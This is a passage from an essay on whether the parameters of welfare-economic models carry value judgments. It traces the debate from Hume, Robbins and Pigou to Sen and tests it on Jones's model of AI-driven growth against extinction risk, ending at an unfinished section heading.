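# Facts and Values in the Parameters of Welfare-Economic Models

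## The charge, and the model on which it is tested

Welfare economics ranks policies, and whole states of society, by how well off they leave people. Its models use parameters such as a growth rate, the probability of a disaster, and the value of a year of life. Economists often describe these as technical inputs that anyone with the right data could estimate, and they leave the ethics to whoever reads the result.

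Critics who draw on the economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Hilary Putnam charge that nobody can divide the work so cleanly. They argue that some of the numbers contain a judgment about what is good or what matters, so an economist who picks one takes a moral position, knowingly or not.

That charge is easier to judge on one model, with few enough numbers that a reader can look at each, than in general terms. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford University, built such a model in 2023 to weigh the growth that advanced AI might bring against the chance that AI kills everyone. The charge makes little sense without three older ideas, which come first: David Hume's gap between "is" and "ought", the economists' split between positive and normative work, and the social welfare function.

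### Is and ought

In Book III, Part I of his *Treatise of Human Nature*, Hume remarks that every moral system he has met begins with statements of what is the case about God or human affairs, and then moves without notice to statements of what ought to be. He writes that "ought" expresses "some new relation or affirmation", and that an author who introduces it must explain why it follows from statements of such a different kind.

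If a drug kills one patient in ten thousand, that is a fact about the drug, but it does not follow that doctors ought to stop prescribing it. That conclusion also requires the premise that the relief the drug brings does not justify one death in ten thousand, and this premise is not another fact about the drug.

Hume had his own explanation of the gap. If you examine a wilful murder from every side, he says, you will find passions, motives, volitions and thoughts, but no further fact that is the vice. You find the vice only when you look into yourself and feel disapproval. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume’s Moral Philosophy* explains that people still need reason to discover the facts of a situation and the effects of a practice over time. The facts must then prompt a sentiment before anyone makes a moral judgment.

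Scholars disagree about whether Hume ruled out every inference from "is" to "ought" or raised a difficulty that he then overcame himself. On both readings, a writer who moves from data to advice has to make that step explicit, and the gap lies between separate statements. Hume's remark about "ought" does not settle whether a single statement or number could be both factual and evaluative, and the charge against welfare models depends on that possibility.

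### Positive and normative economics

Economists used a similar distinction to divide up their work. John Stuart Mill wrote in 1844 that the language of science is "this is" and the language of art is "do this". John Neville Keynes, father of John Maynard Keynes, gave the distinction its lasting terms in *The Scope and Method of Political Economy* (1891), which defined positive economics as systematic knowledge of what is and normative economics as systematic knowledge of the criteria for what ought to be. He added a separate "art" of political economy, a set of rules for reaching a given end, which most later economists folded into normative economics. How many jobs a minimum wage destroys is a positive question, and whether higher pay for the workers who keep their jobs makes up for that loss is a normative one.

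Keynes feared that anyone who tried to answer positive and normative questions at once would answer neither clearly. Badiei, in *The Relationship Between Normative and Positive Economics in Keynes, Friedman and Popper*, points out that he still counted normative work as a science, because logic and ethics are sciences too although they deal with right reasoning and right conduct. His British predecessors had denied that it was one. Colander and Su, in *Making sense of economists’ positive-normative distinction*, add that Keynes expected the separation to protect ethics, because economists who kept the ethical side of a practical problem apart would be less likely to overlook it. They use this history against Putnam, who traces the economists' distinction to logical positivism, an early twentieth-century movement whose members held that ethical statements have no meaning that argument could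 settle. They are right that the distinction is older than the movement, but this does not show that economists can maintain it in a particular model.

The version that most economists absorbed comes from Milton Friedman. In *The Methodology of Positive Economics*, first published in 1953, Friedman (1966) calls positive economics "in principle independent of any particular ethical position" and judges it by the accuracy of its predictions. He also guesses that disinterested citizens in the West disagree about policy mostly because they predict different consequences, and only secondarily because they hold different basic values. For example, supporters of a minimum wage predict that it will reduce poverty and opponents predict that it will increase poverty, but both want people to earn a living wage. If he is right, better positive economics would settle much of what looks like moral conflict.

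Badiei objects that people can use positive economics to work out how to reach a goal, but not to choose the goal. Friedman conceded something close to this when he wrote that two people may agree on all the consequences of a law and still differ over whether they want it. He offered his guess about the sources of disagreement as an empirical claim, which evidence could overturn.

### The social welfare function

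A social welfare function is a formula for ranking outcomes in a model. It takes the well-being of each person in a state of society and returns a single score, which shows which of two states is better. Abram Bergson introduced the idea in 1938 and Paul Samuelson elaborated it in 1947, according to The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics. Bergson wanted to state exactly which value judgments a claim about maximum welfare rests on.

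An example with two people and two possible societies shows what the formula does. In the first society, each person has an income of 10. In the second, one has 4 and the other has 18. If the formula adds up incomes, the second society scores higher, 22 to 20. If it adds up the natural logarithms of incomes, which gives an extra unit less weight the richer the person who receives it, the first scores higher, about 4.6 to 4.3. Both formulas use the same facts about the two societies, but they differ in how much they count a gain to someone who already has a lot.

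In a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Economics and Economic Justice*, Samuelson held that an economist may work out the consequences of value judgments whether or not he shares them. This is the best support for the technical view of welfare models. On that view, the values are visible in the formula, and a reader who rejects them can substitute another formula. The disputed part of the view is that the numbers that go into the formula are ordinary facts, or estimates of facts.

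### Growth against extinction

In the National Bureau of Economic Research working paper *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) assumes that society can run an advanced AI for as long as it likes and then stop. *American Economic Review: Insights* published the paper as *The AI Dilemma* (Jones 2024).

While the AI runs, consumption per person grows at a yearly rate g, the growth boost. If it starts at c₀, then after T years it stands at

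c = c₀ · e^(gT)

where e is the base of natural logarithms, about 2.718. This is ordinary compound growth. At 10% a year, consumption reaches about 2.7 times its starting level after ten years.

Each year of use also brings a probability δ, the hazard rate, that the AI ends humanity. The chance that humanity survives T years of use is

S(T) = e^(−δT)

With δ at 1%, this is about 90% after ten years and keeps falling.

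Jones then removes time from the problem. Society picks T, and all the growth and all the risk arrive at once. A summary for non-economists, *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, compares this to a single roll of a die. If humanity survives the roll, everyone consumes the higher amount c for ever, with no further growth.

The welfare formula is a simple one. Each of N people gets utility u(c) every year, where utility is the model's measure of how well a person's life goes at a given level of consumption. Future years count for less, at a discount rate ρ. Over an endless future this adds up to N·u(c)/ρ. If the AI kills everyone, the total is zero, because Jones sets the utility of death at zero. Multiplying the value of the surviving world by the probability of reaching it gives expected welfare:

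EU = e^(−δT) · (N/ρ) · u(c₀·e^(gT))

N and ρ multiply the whole expression by the same factor whatever T is, so they change the total but do not affect which T is best.

Jones gives death a score of zero and calls this a free normalization, meaning that he could have picked any other number and shifted the rest of the scale to match. Once death scores zero, though, life has to score above zero, or a planner who followed the model would prefer people dead. The standard utility formula can produce negative scores, so Jones adds a constant ū ("u-bar") that raises the score for life above zero.

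How long should the AI run? Consider one more year. The cost is a probability δ of losing everything, which for each person is a loss of δ·u(c). The benefit is that consumption rises by g·c, and each extra unit of it is worth u′(c), the marginal utility of consumption, which is the utility that one more unit brings. The extra year is worth having as long as

δ · u(c) ≤ g · c · u′(c)

Dividing both sides by c·u′(c) turns utility into consumption and gives

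δ · v(c) ≤ g, where v(c) = u(c) / (c · u′(c))

The quantity v(c) is the value of a year of life, expressed as a multiple of a year's consumption. Jones puts it at about 6 for the United States today, working back from estimates of what people give up for small cuts in their risk of death. So society should go on using the AI until

v(c) = g/δ

Jones calls g/δ, the growth rate AI brings divided by its yearly risk, the "A.I. Benefit-Cost" ratio. If AI brought 30% growth at a 1% yearly risk, society should keep it running until a year of life was worth thirty years' consumption. If a year of life is already worth more than g/δ years' consumption, society should never switch the AI on.

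The rule gives a stopping point only if v(c) rises as people grow richer, as it does in the cases Jones concentrates on. Richer people lose more by dying, since their lives contain more utility, and they gain less from additional consumption. How quickly v(c) rises depends on the curvature of utility.

### Curvature

Utility rises steeply with consumption at first, then flattens out as consumption grows. The parameter γ (gamma) measures how sharply this curve bends. Jones told the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), for its *At what point do we decide AI’s risks outweigh its promise?*, that an extra thousand dollars is "really valuable when you’re poor and less valuable when you’re ...", and γ determines how much less. When a person's consumption doubles, the value of one more dollar falls to half its previous value if γ is 1, to a quarter if γ is 2 and to an eighth if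 γ is 3.

Economists also call γ the coefficient of relative risk aversion, because the curvature it measures also determines a person's attitude to gambles. Suppose someone is offered a coin toss that will either double or halve her consumption for good. If γ is 1 (log utility), she is indifferent between tossing the coin and keeping her current consumption. If γ is 2, she refuses the toss and would accept a certain cut of up to 20% to avoid it.

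The two cases also differ in whether utility has a ceiling, which matters a great deal when growth is very fast. Log utility rises ever more slowly but never stops rising, so enough extra consumption can make up for almost any risk. When γ is above 1, utility cannot exceed the constant ū. If today's consumption is 1 and ū is chosen, as in Jones, so that a year of life is worth 6 years' consumption, then with γ at 2 utility today is 6 and the ceiling is 7, so even infinite consumption could raise the value of a life by only a sixth.

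### Forty years, or four and a half

Jones takes g to be 10% a year, five times the average US growth rate over the past 150 years, and δ to be 1%, a figure he chose for illustration. The ratio g/δ is therefore 10, so society should run the AI until a year of life, now worth 6 years' consumption, is worth 10.

With log utility the arithmetic is short. In this case v(c) equals utility itself, and utility rises with the logarithm of consumption. Under steady growth the logarithm goes up by g every year. After T years of AI, then, the value of a year of life is v₀ + gT, where v₀ is its value today. Setting this equal to g/δ and solving for T gives

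T* = (g/δ − v₀) / g = (10 − 6) / 0.1 = 40 years

Over forty years at 10%, consumption grows by a factor of e⁴, or about 55. The chance of surviving is e^(−0.4), about 67%, which leaves about a one-in-three chance that everyone dies. For comparison, American income per person has risen about 18-fold since 1870, and living standards in the United States today are around 50 times those of the least developed countries.

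The planner continues for so long because each year's growth outweighs the risk of death until year forty. At the start, another year of AI brings 10% growth and a 1% chance that each person loses a life worth six years' consumption, an expected loss of 6% of a year's consumption. By year forty, life is worth ten years' consumption, the expected loss has reached 10%, and the planner stops. Over the whole gamble, expected utility rises only modestly, from 6 to about 6.7 on the model's scale, because society exchanges a certain life worth 6 for a two-thirds chance of a life worth 10.

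If γ is 2 and nothing else changes, a year of life is still worth 6 today, but its value rises much faster, linearly with consumption, following v(c) = 7c − 1, where today's consumption is 1. It reaches 10 when consumption has grown by 57%, which takes four and a half years at 10% annual growth. The risk of extinction over that time is about 4%. Raising γ to 3 roughly halves these figures again.

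| Curvature γ | Consumption when AI stops (today = 1) | Years of AI use | Risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (log utility) | 54.6 | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 1.57 | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 1.27 | 2.4 | 2% |

Every row has the same growth boost, the same hazard rate and the same value of life today. Two planners could agree on every forecast about AI and still disagree over whether a one-in-three chance of extinction is worth taking, only because they use different values of γ. Friedman guessed that such disagreements usually come down to prediction. This example would fit his guess only if economists could discover γ the way they discover a growth rate.

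Jones acknowledges that the model leaves out a good deal. Spending on safety might lower the hazard rate, which could make it better to wait. The planner also treats a 10% chance that everybody dies as just as bad as the certain death of a tenth of the population, since each person faces the same 10% risk in both cases. Jones notes that many people feel these are not the same, and that their view could justify taking less risk than his figures allow.

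### Who could set the numbers?

Jones does not offer the forty years as advice. He writes that the right answer depends on "parameters that we cannot precisely quantify", and he told SIEPR that his results are neither predictive nor prescriptive. According to the charge, some parameters would stay unsettled even if more research supplied the missing evidence, though a quick reader could take Jones's phrase to describe only a lack of evidence.

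One way to tell the two situations apart is to imagine a technician who knows every relevant fact, makes no mistakes in statistics, and has no view at all about what is good or what matters. N and ρ cancel, so she can leave them blank. She would have to fill in the rest:

- The hazard rate δ, the yearly probability that the use of advanced AI ends humanity. Nobody has a record of past extinctions to count. If the evidence supports a range of figures, can she pick one without asking which mistake would be worse?
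- The growth boost g, the yearly growth of consumption per person while the AI runs. Can she forecast it before anyone has decided what to count as consumption?
- The value of a year of life today, v₀, which Jones sets at 6. Can she read it off the choices people make about small risks to themselves, and then use it to price the death of everyone?
- The curvature γ. Can she measure it from the way people treat gambles, or does she need an opinion on how much a gain to someone already comfortable ought to count?
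- The zero for death. For one person it only fixes where the scale starts. Is that still all it does when the deaths include everyone, and nobody is left to have descendants?

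## Robbins and the comparison of one person's satisfaction with another's

Long before Jones needed a value for γ, economists argued over whether a gain to a well-off person counts for less than the same gain to a poor person. In 1932 most English economists thought that it did, and that economics had proved it. Lionel Robbins, a professor at the London School of Economics (LSE), replied that economics could not prove this. Much of economists' later reluctance to mix ethics with their models goes back to him.

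### Pigou's transfer

The best-known case for the majority view came from the Cambridge economist Arthur Cecil Pigou, whose 1920 book *The Economics of Welfare* made welfare economics a separate branch of economics. Pigou argued that transferring income from a rich man to a poor man "of similar temperament" raises total satisfaction, because it satisfies stronger wants at the expense of weaker ones, provided the transfer does not shrink the national income.

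Suppose utility is the natural logarithm of income, and £100 a year passes from someone with £2,000 to someone with £500. The richer person loses 0.05 units of utility, the poorer one gains 0.18, and the total rises by 0.13. Pigou thought this kind of reasoning understates the benefit, because rich people get much of their satisfaction from being richer than others, and they keep that part if all their incomes fall together.

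The argument assumes that the rich and the poor are "of similar temperament". Pigou conceded that if the rich naturally got more satisfaction than the poor from any given income, the gain would be seriously doubtful. He also considered a milder possibility, that upbringing has made the rich better at enjoying money. He answered that poor people who keep a higher income for long enough, or whose children grow up with it, learn to make use of it, so the transfer itself removes the difference. This is a reason to expect the two groups to become more alike, but it doesn't provide a way to check whether they have.

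### From one person to two

Robbins (1932) criticized the argument in the last chapter of his *Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science*. Its proponents reasoned that the more anyone has of a thing, the less he values one more unit of it, so a man values an additional pound less as his income rises. They concluded that a rich man values an additional pound less than a poor man does, and that a transfer from the rich man to the poor man therefore raises total satisfaction. Robbins accepted that one man values an additional pound less as he grows richer, but he objected to extending this to a comparison between two men.

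Economists can explain prices without comparing one person's satisfaction with another's. To explain why a customer buys a loaf for sixpence, an economist has to know that the customer prefers the loaf to anything else sixpence would buy, and that the baker prefers the sixpence to the loaf. The economist does not have to know whether the customer enjoys the loaf more than the baker enjoys the money.

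Robbins then asked how two observers would settle a disagreement. If they disagree about whether A prefers one good to another, they can ask A, or offer him both and see which he chooses. But if they disagree about whether A gets more satisfaction from £1,000 than B gets from £2,000, asking may not help, because each man may claim to be the more satisfied. A blood test would not measure satisfaction, and neither man can observe the other's mind.

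Suppose the richer person in the transfer example gets ten times as much satisfaction as the poorer one from every level of income. His loss is then 0.51 instead of 0.05, and the transfer lowers total satisfaction. Any multiple above about 3.6 would have this effect. Yet he would still buy the same things and accept the same bets, because multiplying all his utilities by ten does not change how he ranks his options. An economist who watched him for a lifetime might learn how sharply his utility curve bends, but not how his satisfaction compares with someone else's.

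Robbins admitted that people make such comparisons every day, and that Western tax systems assume equal satisfaction from equal incomes in similar circumstances. He thought this a convenient convention, and in the second edition, of 1935, he added that he firmly believed societies that assume otherwise to be unstable. But if someone from a caste society claimed that his caste got ten times as much satisfaction from a given income as a lower caste, Robbins thought that others could call the claim hateful but could not refute it.

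Robbins excluded comparisons of different people's satisfaction from science because nobody can test them and because they contain a conventional valuation, which makes them normative. Mongin (2008), in *Robbins and the Separation of Ethics and Economics*, points out that these are different objections. If a comparison is a claim about what goes on in two minds, it may be an untestable fact, which has nothing to do with ethics. If it is a valuation, it doesn't matter that it can't be tested. Robbins seems to have shifted between the two. In the first edition he wrote that in our hearts we do not believe people to be equally capable of satisfaction. In the second he wrote instead that we do not regard their satisfactions as equally valuable.

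Robbins's critics mostly attacked his standard of proof. Lindley Fraser, in 1932, conceded that no one could establish a comparison beyond doubt but replied that all social life involves such uncertainty. T. W. Hutchison, in 1938, proposed to define the comparison by how people react to stimuli, which observers can agree on. Robbins's remark about blood already answers Hutchison, since a test of reactions measures reactions and not satisfaction. But Robbins's standard is so demanding that it would also stop anyone from claiming, as a matter of science, that a man with a crushed hand suffers more than a man with a paper cut. Robbins seems right that observation alone does not fix the scale on which economists add up different people's utilities, but he is less convincing if he means that evidence has no bearing on any comparison.

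### Disagreement about ends

Robbins also made a separate, broader claim about ends. Economic analysis can often help people agree about means, he wrote, but if they disagree about ends, "it is a case of thy blood or mine" unless they choose to tolerate each other. On a moral question such as whether it is wrong to charge interest, "there is no room for argument". He imagined a committee of Jeremy Bentham, Buddha, Lenin and the head of the United States Steel Corporation. They would never agree on the ethics of usury, but they might produce a majority report on what happens when the state regulates interest rates, with Lenin perhaps dissenting.

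A person could accept either of Robbins's claims and reject the other. Someone might hold that nobody can measure one person's satisfaction against another's, and still think that there are good and bad arguments about how to treat the poor. Someone else might think that brain scans will one day settle the comparison, and still regard the choice of ends as a matter of taste. Robbins himself made part of this point when he wrote that even if economists could prove that a policy raised total satisfaction, it would not follow that anyone ought to adopt it unless raising total satisfaction were also shown to be an obligation.

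Robbins also left economists more to do in a dispute about ends than his talk of blood suggests. He noted that citizens who want to protect farming tend to think only about the farms. An economist can show them what they would give up and whether protecting farming is compatible with their other aims, which is a kind of argument about ends. Mongin adds that most ends are also means to something further. In the 1970s, economists discussed Friedman's rule that the money supply should grow at a fixed yearly rate as though it were a goal, and they did so peacefully because they saw the rule as a way to keep inflation low and stable. So the claim that there is no room for argument could hold, at most, for ends that serve no further end, and Amartya Sen questioned whether anyone can show that a given value judgment is of that kind.

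### Harrod's objection

Robbins's colleagues saw his argument as a threat to their profession. Edwin Cannan, whom Robbins had criticised by name, asked in 1932 whether professors of economics really had to announce that they did not know what "better off" means. Roy Harrod, an Oxford economist, put the objection most strongly in 1938. He argued that almost every policy helps some people and hurts others, so economists who cannot compare the gains with the losses can recommend almost nothing. Scarantino's *On the Role of Values in Economic Science* quotes his conclusion that the economist as adviser is then "completely stultified". Harrod added that economics was so full of conjecture elsewhere that it was a little ridiculous to be strict about this one point.

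Robbins replied in the same journal that December with *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, which a 1997 collection of his papers reprints. He recalled that he had started out as a utilitarian who thought policy should maximise total satisfaction, and that he had found his own conclusion hard to accept. He agreed with Harrod that it left economics as a science unable to prescribe anything. But he said he had only recognised that a field economists took to be free of normative elements had some concealed in it, and he called the practical implications of the disagreement "very slender". He had never told economists to keep quiet about policy. In the *Essay* he compared them with botanists, who may have opinions about the layout of gardens although botany is not aesthetics. He also did not dismiss comparisons between people as meaningless. An article on *Mises Wire*, the opinion site of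 the Mises Institute, makes this point against economists of the Austrian school who claim him as an ally.

Harrod objected to what economics would lose under Robbins's view, and Robbins accepted that loss. But Harrod still wanted economists' advice to carry the authority of science, while Robbins thought it should not have that authority on questions of who should gain and who should lose.

Harrod also pointed out that there are usually countless means to any given end, so an economist who recommends one has to choose by some standard. This point is harder to answer with Robbins's distinction between means and ends. If a minister wants less unemployment, the economist may suggest lower wages or higher public borrowing, which would burden different people. Even if the economist leaves that choice to the minister, as Robbins could propose, the economist has already chosen which two of hundreds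 of options to list.

### Weber, Hume and the missing step

Robbins concluded that economics and ethics cannot be combined "in any form but mere juxtaposition". Mongin, an economist and philosopher, finds two arguments for this conclusion in the *Essay* and thinks neither establishes it.

The first comes from Max Weber, the German sociologist, who held that a scholar can study which means serve an end without judging whether the end is worth pursuing. Mongin replies that economists mostly reason about preferences and constraints, not ends and means. For example, Robinson Crusoe has too little wood both to fence his land and to make good fires. To work out how to divide the wood, an economist needs to know not only that he wants a fence and fires, but how he ranks every combination of fence, fire and wood used up.

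Crusoe can supply his own ranking, but no single person can supply one for a society. If a politician asks only for a better way to raise taxes with a balanced budget, the economist has to build the ranking himself, and Mongin holds, with Bergson and Sen, that doing so involves value judgments. Robbins might ask the politician to say what he means by "better", but that would keep the economist neutral only if the politician could give a complete ranking, which politicians seldom have.

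The other argument is Hume's rule that no "ought" follows from an "is" alone. Mongin accepts the rule but points out that it doesn't prevent economists from starting with value judgments and deducing both factual and moral conclusions from them. An economic theory can logically include "We should try to maintain full employment" as a premise.

Mongin borrows an example from the philosopher Charles Pigden to show how little follows from the rule. Nobody can deduce a conclusion about hedgehogs from premises that never mention them, because a valid deduction does not bring in new subject matter, but this is no reason to exclude hedgehogs from zoology.

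Robbins therefore needs a further reason for leaving value judgments out. One possible reason, which John Neville Keynes gave, is that scientists work better if they do not mix the search for causes with moral questions. But Keynes kept normative economics as a separate branch. Mongin argues that to exclude it altogether, Robbins has to hold that nobody can reason about values. This was the view of the emotivists, philosophers of the 1930s who thought that moral sentences only express feelings. Mongin reports that philosophers now mostly reject it, and that even those who accept it would probably allow some reasoned discussion of moral questions. If he is right, the separation of economics from ethics depends on Robbins's least defended claim, that there is no room for argument about ends. Robbins's narrower point about comparing satisfactions does not need that claim, so it still holds.

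Scarantino reads Robbins more sympathetically, as wanting to exclude only moral and political values, and only from the formulation and testing of hypotheses. On this reading, Robbins had no reason to resist epistemic values, such as scientists' preference for theories that are accurate, simple and consistent. He could also accept that an economist's politics affect which problems she studies and what she does with the results. Scarantino calls this a separatist view and thinks it is still a live position, though so is the view of the critics, who doubt that economists can decide how much evidence is enough without considering the consequences of a mistake.

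This is a fairer account of what Robbins was trying to protect, and it is the one that matters to the technician who has to fill in Jones's parameters. She can work with a theory that involves values, as long as she can estimate each parameter without consulting her moral or political ones.

### Could the winners pay the losers?

Economists who accepted Robbins's point about comparisons still wanted to give advice. Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks, who had both belonged to his circle at the LSE, tried to do so without comparing one person's satisfaction with another's. In *The Foundations of Welfare Economics*, Hicks (1939) warned that if economists gave up judging policy, the result might be the "euthanasia of our science". He likened the people in an economy to thermometers that work on different principles. An economist has to weight their readings to combine them into one temperature, and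 Hicks saw no reason to prefer any set of weights, including equal weights, to another.

Kaldor avoided this problem by asking whether the people who gain from a policy could fully compensate those who lose and still come out ahead. Suppose the repeal of a tariff is worth £100 a year to someone with an income of £2,000 and costs £60 a year to someone with an income of £500. The winner could give the loser £70, which would leave both better off, so the repeal passes the test. An economist can check this from the sums of money alone. Kaldor treated whether the winner actually pays as a political question.

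Tibor Scitovsky showed in 1941 that the test could contradict itself. A policy could pass and, once it was in force, its reversal could pass too, so an economist might have to recommend a law and then its repeal. Ian Little objected in 1950 that anyone who recommends a policy because it passes has made a value judgment, namely that a gain is worth having even if the losers get nothing. In the tariff example without payment, repeal raises the winner's log utility by 0.05 and lowers the loser's by 0.13, so Pigou would have opposed it. Hicks had complained that Pigou ignored the difference between a rich man's pound and a poor man's when he added up the national income, but an economist who treats a pass as a reason to act does much the same. Looking back in 1959, Robbins thought the effort largely wasted.

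### Values as inputs

Bergson and Samuelson did not try to avoid value judgments. They wrote them into the social welfare function as assumptions. For two people it could be

W = a · u(A's income) + b · u(B's income)

where a and b are the weights on each person's utility. If a and b are equal, the £100 transfer from rich to poor raises W. If the rich man's weight is ten times the poor man's, as Robbins's visitor from the caste society would have it, the transfer lowers W. The economist can report both results and does not have to settle which weights are right. Bergson applied the same candour to the apparently harmless principle that a change is good if it benefits someone and harms no one. That too, he wrote, is a value proposition.

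Mongin presents this as a break with Robbins, because Bergson and Samuelson wanted value judgments studied inside economics. Bergson said his attitude was perhaps more positive than Robbins's, since he urged economists to study the community's values as well as take them as given. But Robbins had come closer to this position than Mongin allows. In the 1935 edition, three years before Bergson's paper, Robbins added a paragraph saying that economists may take value judgments as postulates and work out what follows. He wrote that applied economics consists of propositions such as "If you want to do this, then you must do that."

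The claim that a model's user, not its author, supplies the ethics comes from this idea. Jones's stopping times fit the claim because each value of γ has its own answer and the reader picks the γ. This arrangement is honest as long as the user can see and change every value judgment in the model. It fails when a number that the author presents as a fact contains a value judgment, or when a simplification introduces one without leaving a number to change.

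### One agent for everyone

Comparisons between people usually enter through a simplification. Jones's formula multiplies the utility of one person, whom economists call a representative agent, by N. This is fine within the model because everyone has the same consumption, tastes and risk of dying, so each person would choose the same stopping time as the planner. Nobody gains at anyone else's expense, so no one has to compare their satisfactions.

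The comparison arises when somebody applies the result to people who are not alike. Suppose two people each consume 1, and AI doubles average consumption to 2. Both might reach 2, or one might reach 3 while the other stays at 1. Nobody yet knows how evenly people would share the gains from AI. A representative agent consumes the average, so both outcomes get the same score. If the modeller scored the two people separately and added the results, the unequal outcome would bring 79% of the gain from the equal one with log utility, and 67% with γ at 2. Anyone who scores the outcomes alike therefore judges that one person's second extra unit fully makes up for the unit the other never gets. This comparison is harsher than Pigou's, and it is of the kind Robbins said no observation could confirm.

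People also differ in their attitude to risk. Suppose that γ is 1 for half the population and 2 for the other half. By Jones's calculation, the first half would want forty years of AI and the second four and a half. They cannot both have their way, because an AI that kills everyone kills both halves. A planner who must pick one date has to weigh the cautious half's loss from running AI for a long time against the bolder half's loss from stopping early, and those losses fall on different people. A modeller who gives the representative agent a single γ makes that choice implicitly. The user can change γ, but the model has no parameter for the weight of each group.

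## Sen's test for whether a value judgment is beyond argument

Robbins held that people who disagree about ends can only fight or leave each other alone. Sen (1967), in *The Nature and Classes of Prescriptive Judgments*, asked how anyone could tell that a disagreement was of this kind. He called a value judgment basic to a person if no conceivable change in that person's factual beliefs would make him revise it, and non-basic if some change would.

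Sen defined "basic" relative to a person, so the same value judgment can be basic for one person and non-basic for another. Someone who thinks lying is wrong because it destroys trust may not object to a lie that could never be discovered, while someone else may think even that lie is wrong.

### How a fact overturns a value judgment

One of Sen's examples is the view that a country is better off when its national income rises at base-year prices. Base-year prices are the prices of one fixed year, used to value every year's output so that inflation is not counted as growth. Suppose a minister holds this view, and national income rises from 100 to 110. An economist then tells her that the richer half of the population's income rose from 80 to 95 while the poorer half's fell from 20 to 15. If she no longer thinks the country is better off, her judgment was non-basic. She could give it up without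 changing her deepest convictions, because she had always cared about the poor and had assumed that growth would reach them.

Sen also traced a judgment back through the reasons behind it, using, like Mongin, the example of a limit on the growth of the money supply. If an economist disputes the theory that too much money causes inflation, a supporter of the limit has a reason to stop supporting it. The supporter may then fall back on the view that the government should do nothing that causes inflation. If she opposes inflation because it impoverishes pensioners, evidence that pensions rise with prices would count against that view too. Sen wrote that one might hope to reach a basic judgment by continuing in this way.

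Sen was answering A. J. Ayer, an English logical positivist, who denied that reasons could support a value judgment in any logical or scientific sense. Ayer left it to sociologists to explain why people respond favourably to some facts and unfavourably to others. Sen replied that two people can discuss a value judgment scientifically whenever it rests on a factual premise. Someone who held only basic judgments could reach all his moral conclusions without knowing any facts, and Sen thought such people were rare.

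A fact can also outweigh a judgment without overturning it. Sen called a judgment compulsive if anyone who accepts it must act on it, whatever the reasons against doing so. "This coat is nicer" is not compulsive, because a shopper who learns that the nicer coat costs ten times as much may buy the other one and still think the first is nicer. Similarly, someone who learns that advanced AI might end humanity may oppose it and still think that growth is good.

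### Why nobody can prove that a judgment is basic

Even a logical positivist could accept the argument so far. In *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy and Other Essays*, Putnam (2002) points out that Hans Reichenbach, a leading positivist, had already allowed rational discussion of what follows from a person's basic imperatives. Sen went further by asking how anyone would recognise a basic judgment.

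The obvious way to test whether a value judgment is basic, or beyond argument, is to ask the person who holds it. Suppose a pacifist says that killing is always wrong. He has not considered every conceivable circumstance, so when he says that nothing would change his mind, he is only predicting his own reaction. A questioner could put invented cases to him, such as an attacker about to shoot a child, or a dying man who begs for a quick end. If the pacifist gives way in any of them, his judgment is non-basic. If he stands firm in a hundred cases, somebody may still think of another that changes his mind. Sen concluded that "some value judgments are demonstrably non-basic, but no value judgment is demonstrably basic".

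Sen returned to the distinction in chapter 5 of *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970). The expanded 2017 edition keeps the original text.

Someone might try to protect a judgment by writing the exceptions into it. The minister could say that a rise in national income is an improvement provided the poor do not lose. This judgment is more careful, but the economist can still ask whether she would hold it if the extra income came from a sixteen-hour working day. She may add another proviso in response, and the next question may lead her to add one more. She would have to complete the list before she could know that no fact could change her judgment.

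### Where argument stops

Robbins's example of a question with no room for argument was whether charging interest on a loan is wrong. Sen asked why both sides' views on interest had to be basic. Suppose one person condemns interest because moneylenders ruin farmers after a bad harvest. If she learns that farmers who cannot borrow at interest lose their land sooner, she may change her mind.

Robbins could answer that she and her opponent never disagreed about ends, since both wanted farmers to keep their land. That answer would preserve his distinction between means and ends but not his example, because he would have to hear both people's reasons before he could say that a quarrel about interest is a quarrel about ends. The same is true of any other topic he might have chosen, so nobody can identify in advance the point at which argument has to stop.

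Robbins's position also conflicts with his own standard of proof. Lovera Nieto (2022), in *Elucidating the Role of Value Judgments in Normative Economics*, explains that Robbins, following Weber, let economists make factual statements about other people's valuations. "This man's view of interest is basic" would be such a statement. But Robbins had excluded comparisons of satisfaction from science because no observation could settle them, and no observation can establish that a judgment is basic either. An economist who tells two people that there is no room for argument between them is therefore claiming more than Robbins allowed science to assert.

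Sen did not prove that argument can always continue. Two people may have reached judgments that neither would revise, even though nobody can demonstrate that they have. A judgment can also be non-basic only because of some far-fetched circumstance. If the pacifist would kill one person to save a billion, his judgment is non-basic, but that does little to settle a dispute over whether his country should have an army. When two people agree on all the facts that bear on their actual choice, more research may not bring them any closer. Robbins could keep this part of his position if he let the people concerned find out, by arguing, whether they were in that situation.

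### "Death has utility zero"

Of the modelling choices in Jones's paper, assigning death a value of zero looks least like a value judgment, since he calls it a free normalization. What could make someone who uses it change her mind about it?

For one person, the zero on its own is a convention. It only fixes where the scale starts, and Jones's stopping times depend only on the gap between the scores for life and death. No fact would lead anyone to revise the zero, so an economist who applied Sen's definition mechanically would have to call it basic, along with the decision to measure height in metres. But Sen's distinction is useful only for judgments, not for conventions.

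Using the same gap for the death of everyone involves a value judgment. Jones's planner scores extinction as N ordinary deaths and adds nothing for the fact that nobody is left. Jones acknowledges that many people reject this. A questioner could ask a modeller who accepts it whether she would still add nothing if she learned that most people would give up a good deal of their own income to make sure that they have descendants. The questioner could also ask whether she would still take nothing off if she learned that the AI systems that replaced humanity would have good lives.

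If the news about descendants moved her, she might decide that a year of life lost in an extinction is worth two years' consumption more than a year lost in an ordinary death. With log utility and Jones's other figures, the planner would stop the AI when a year of life was worth 8 years' consumption instead of 10. This would happen after 20 years instead of 40, and the risk of extinction would fall from 33% to 18%. If the good lives of the AI systems persuaded her to subtract two years' consumption instead, the planner would run the AI for 60 years, with a 45% risk of extinction. If she added four years' consumption, the planner would never switch the AI on.

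A modeller who changed the score for either reason would have shown that her judgment was non-basic. Economists could then help her, for example by studying what people actually sacrifice for later generations. If neither fact changed her mind, she might explain that only the welfare of the people who die counts. The questioner could then look for facts that would make her revise this more general judgment too, though her refusals to revise it would never prove that it was basic.

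In each case the fact has an effect only if she also holds a value of her own. The news that people care about their descendants changes the score only if she thinks what people care about should count, and the news about AI systems changes it only if she thinks their lives can matter.

### Choosing what to describe

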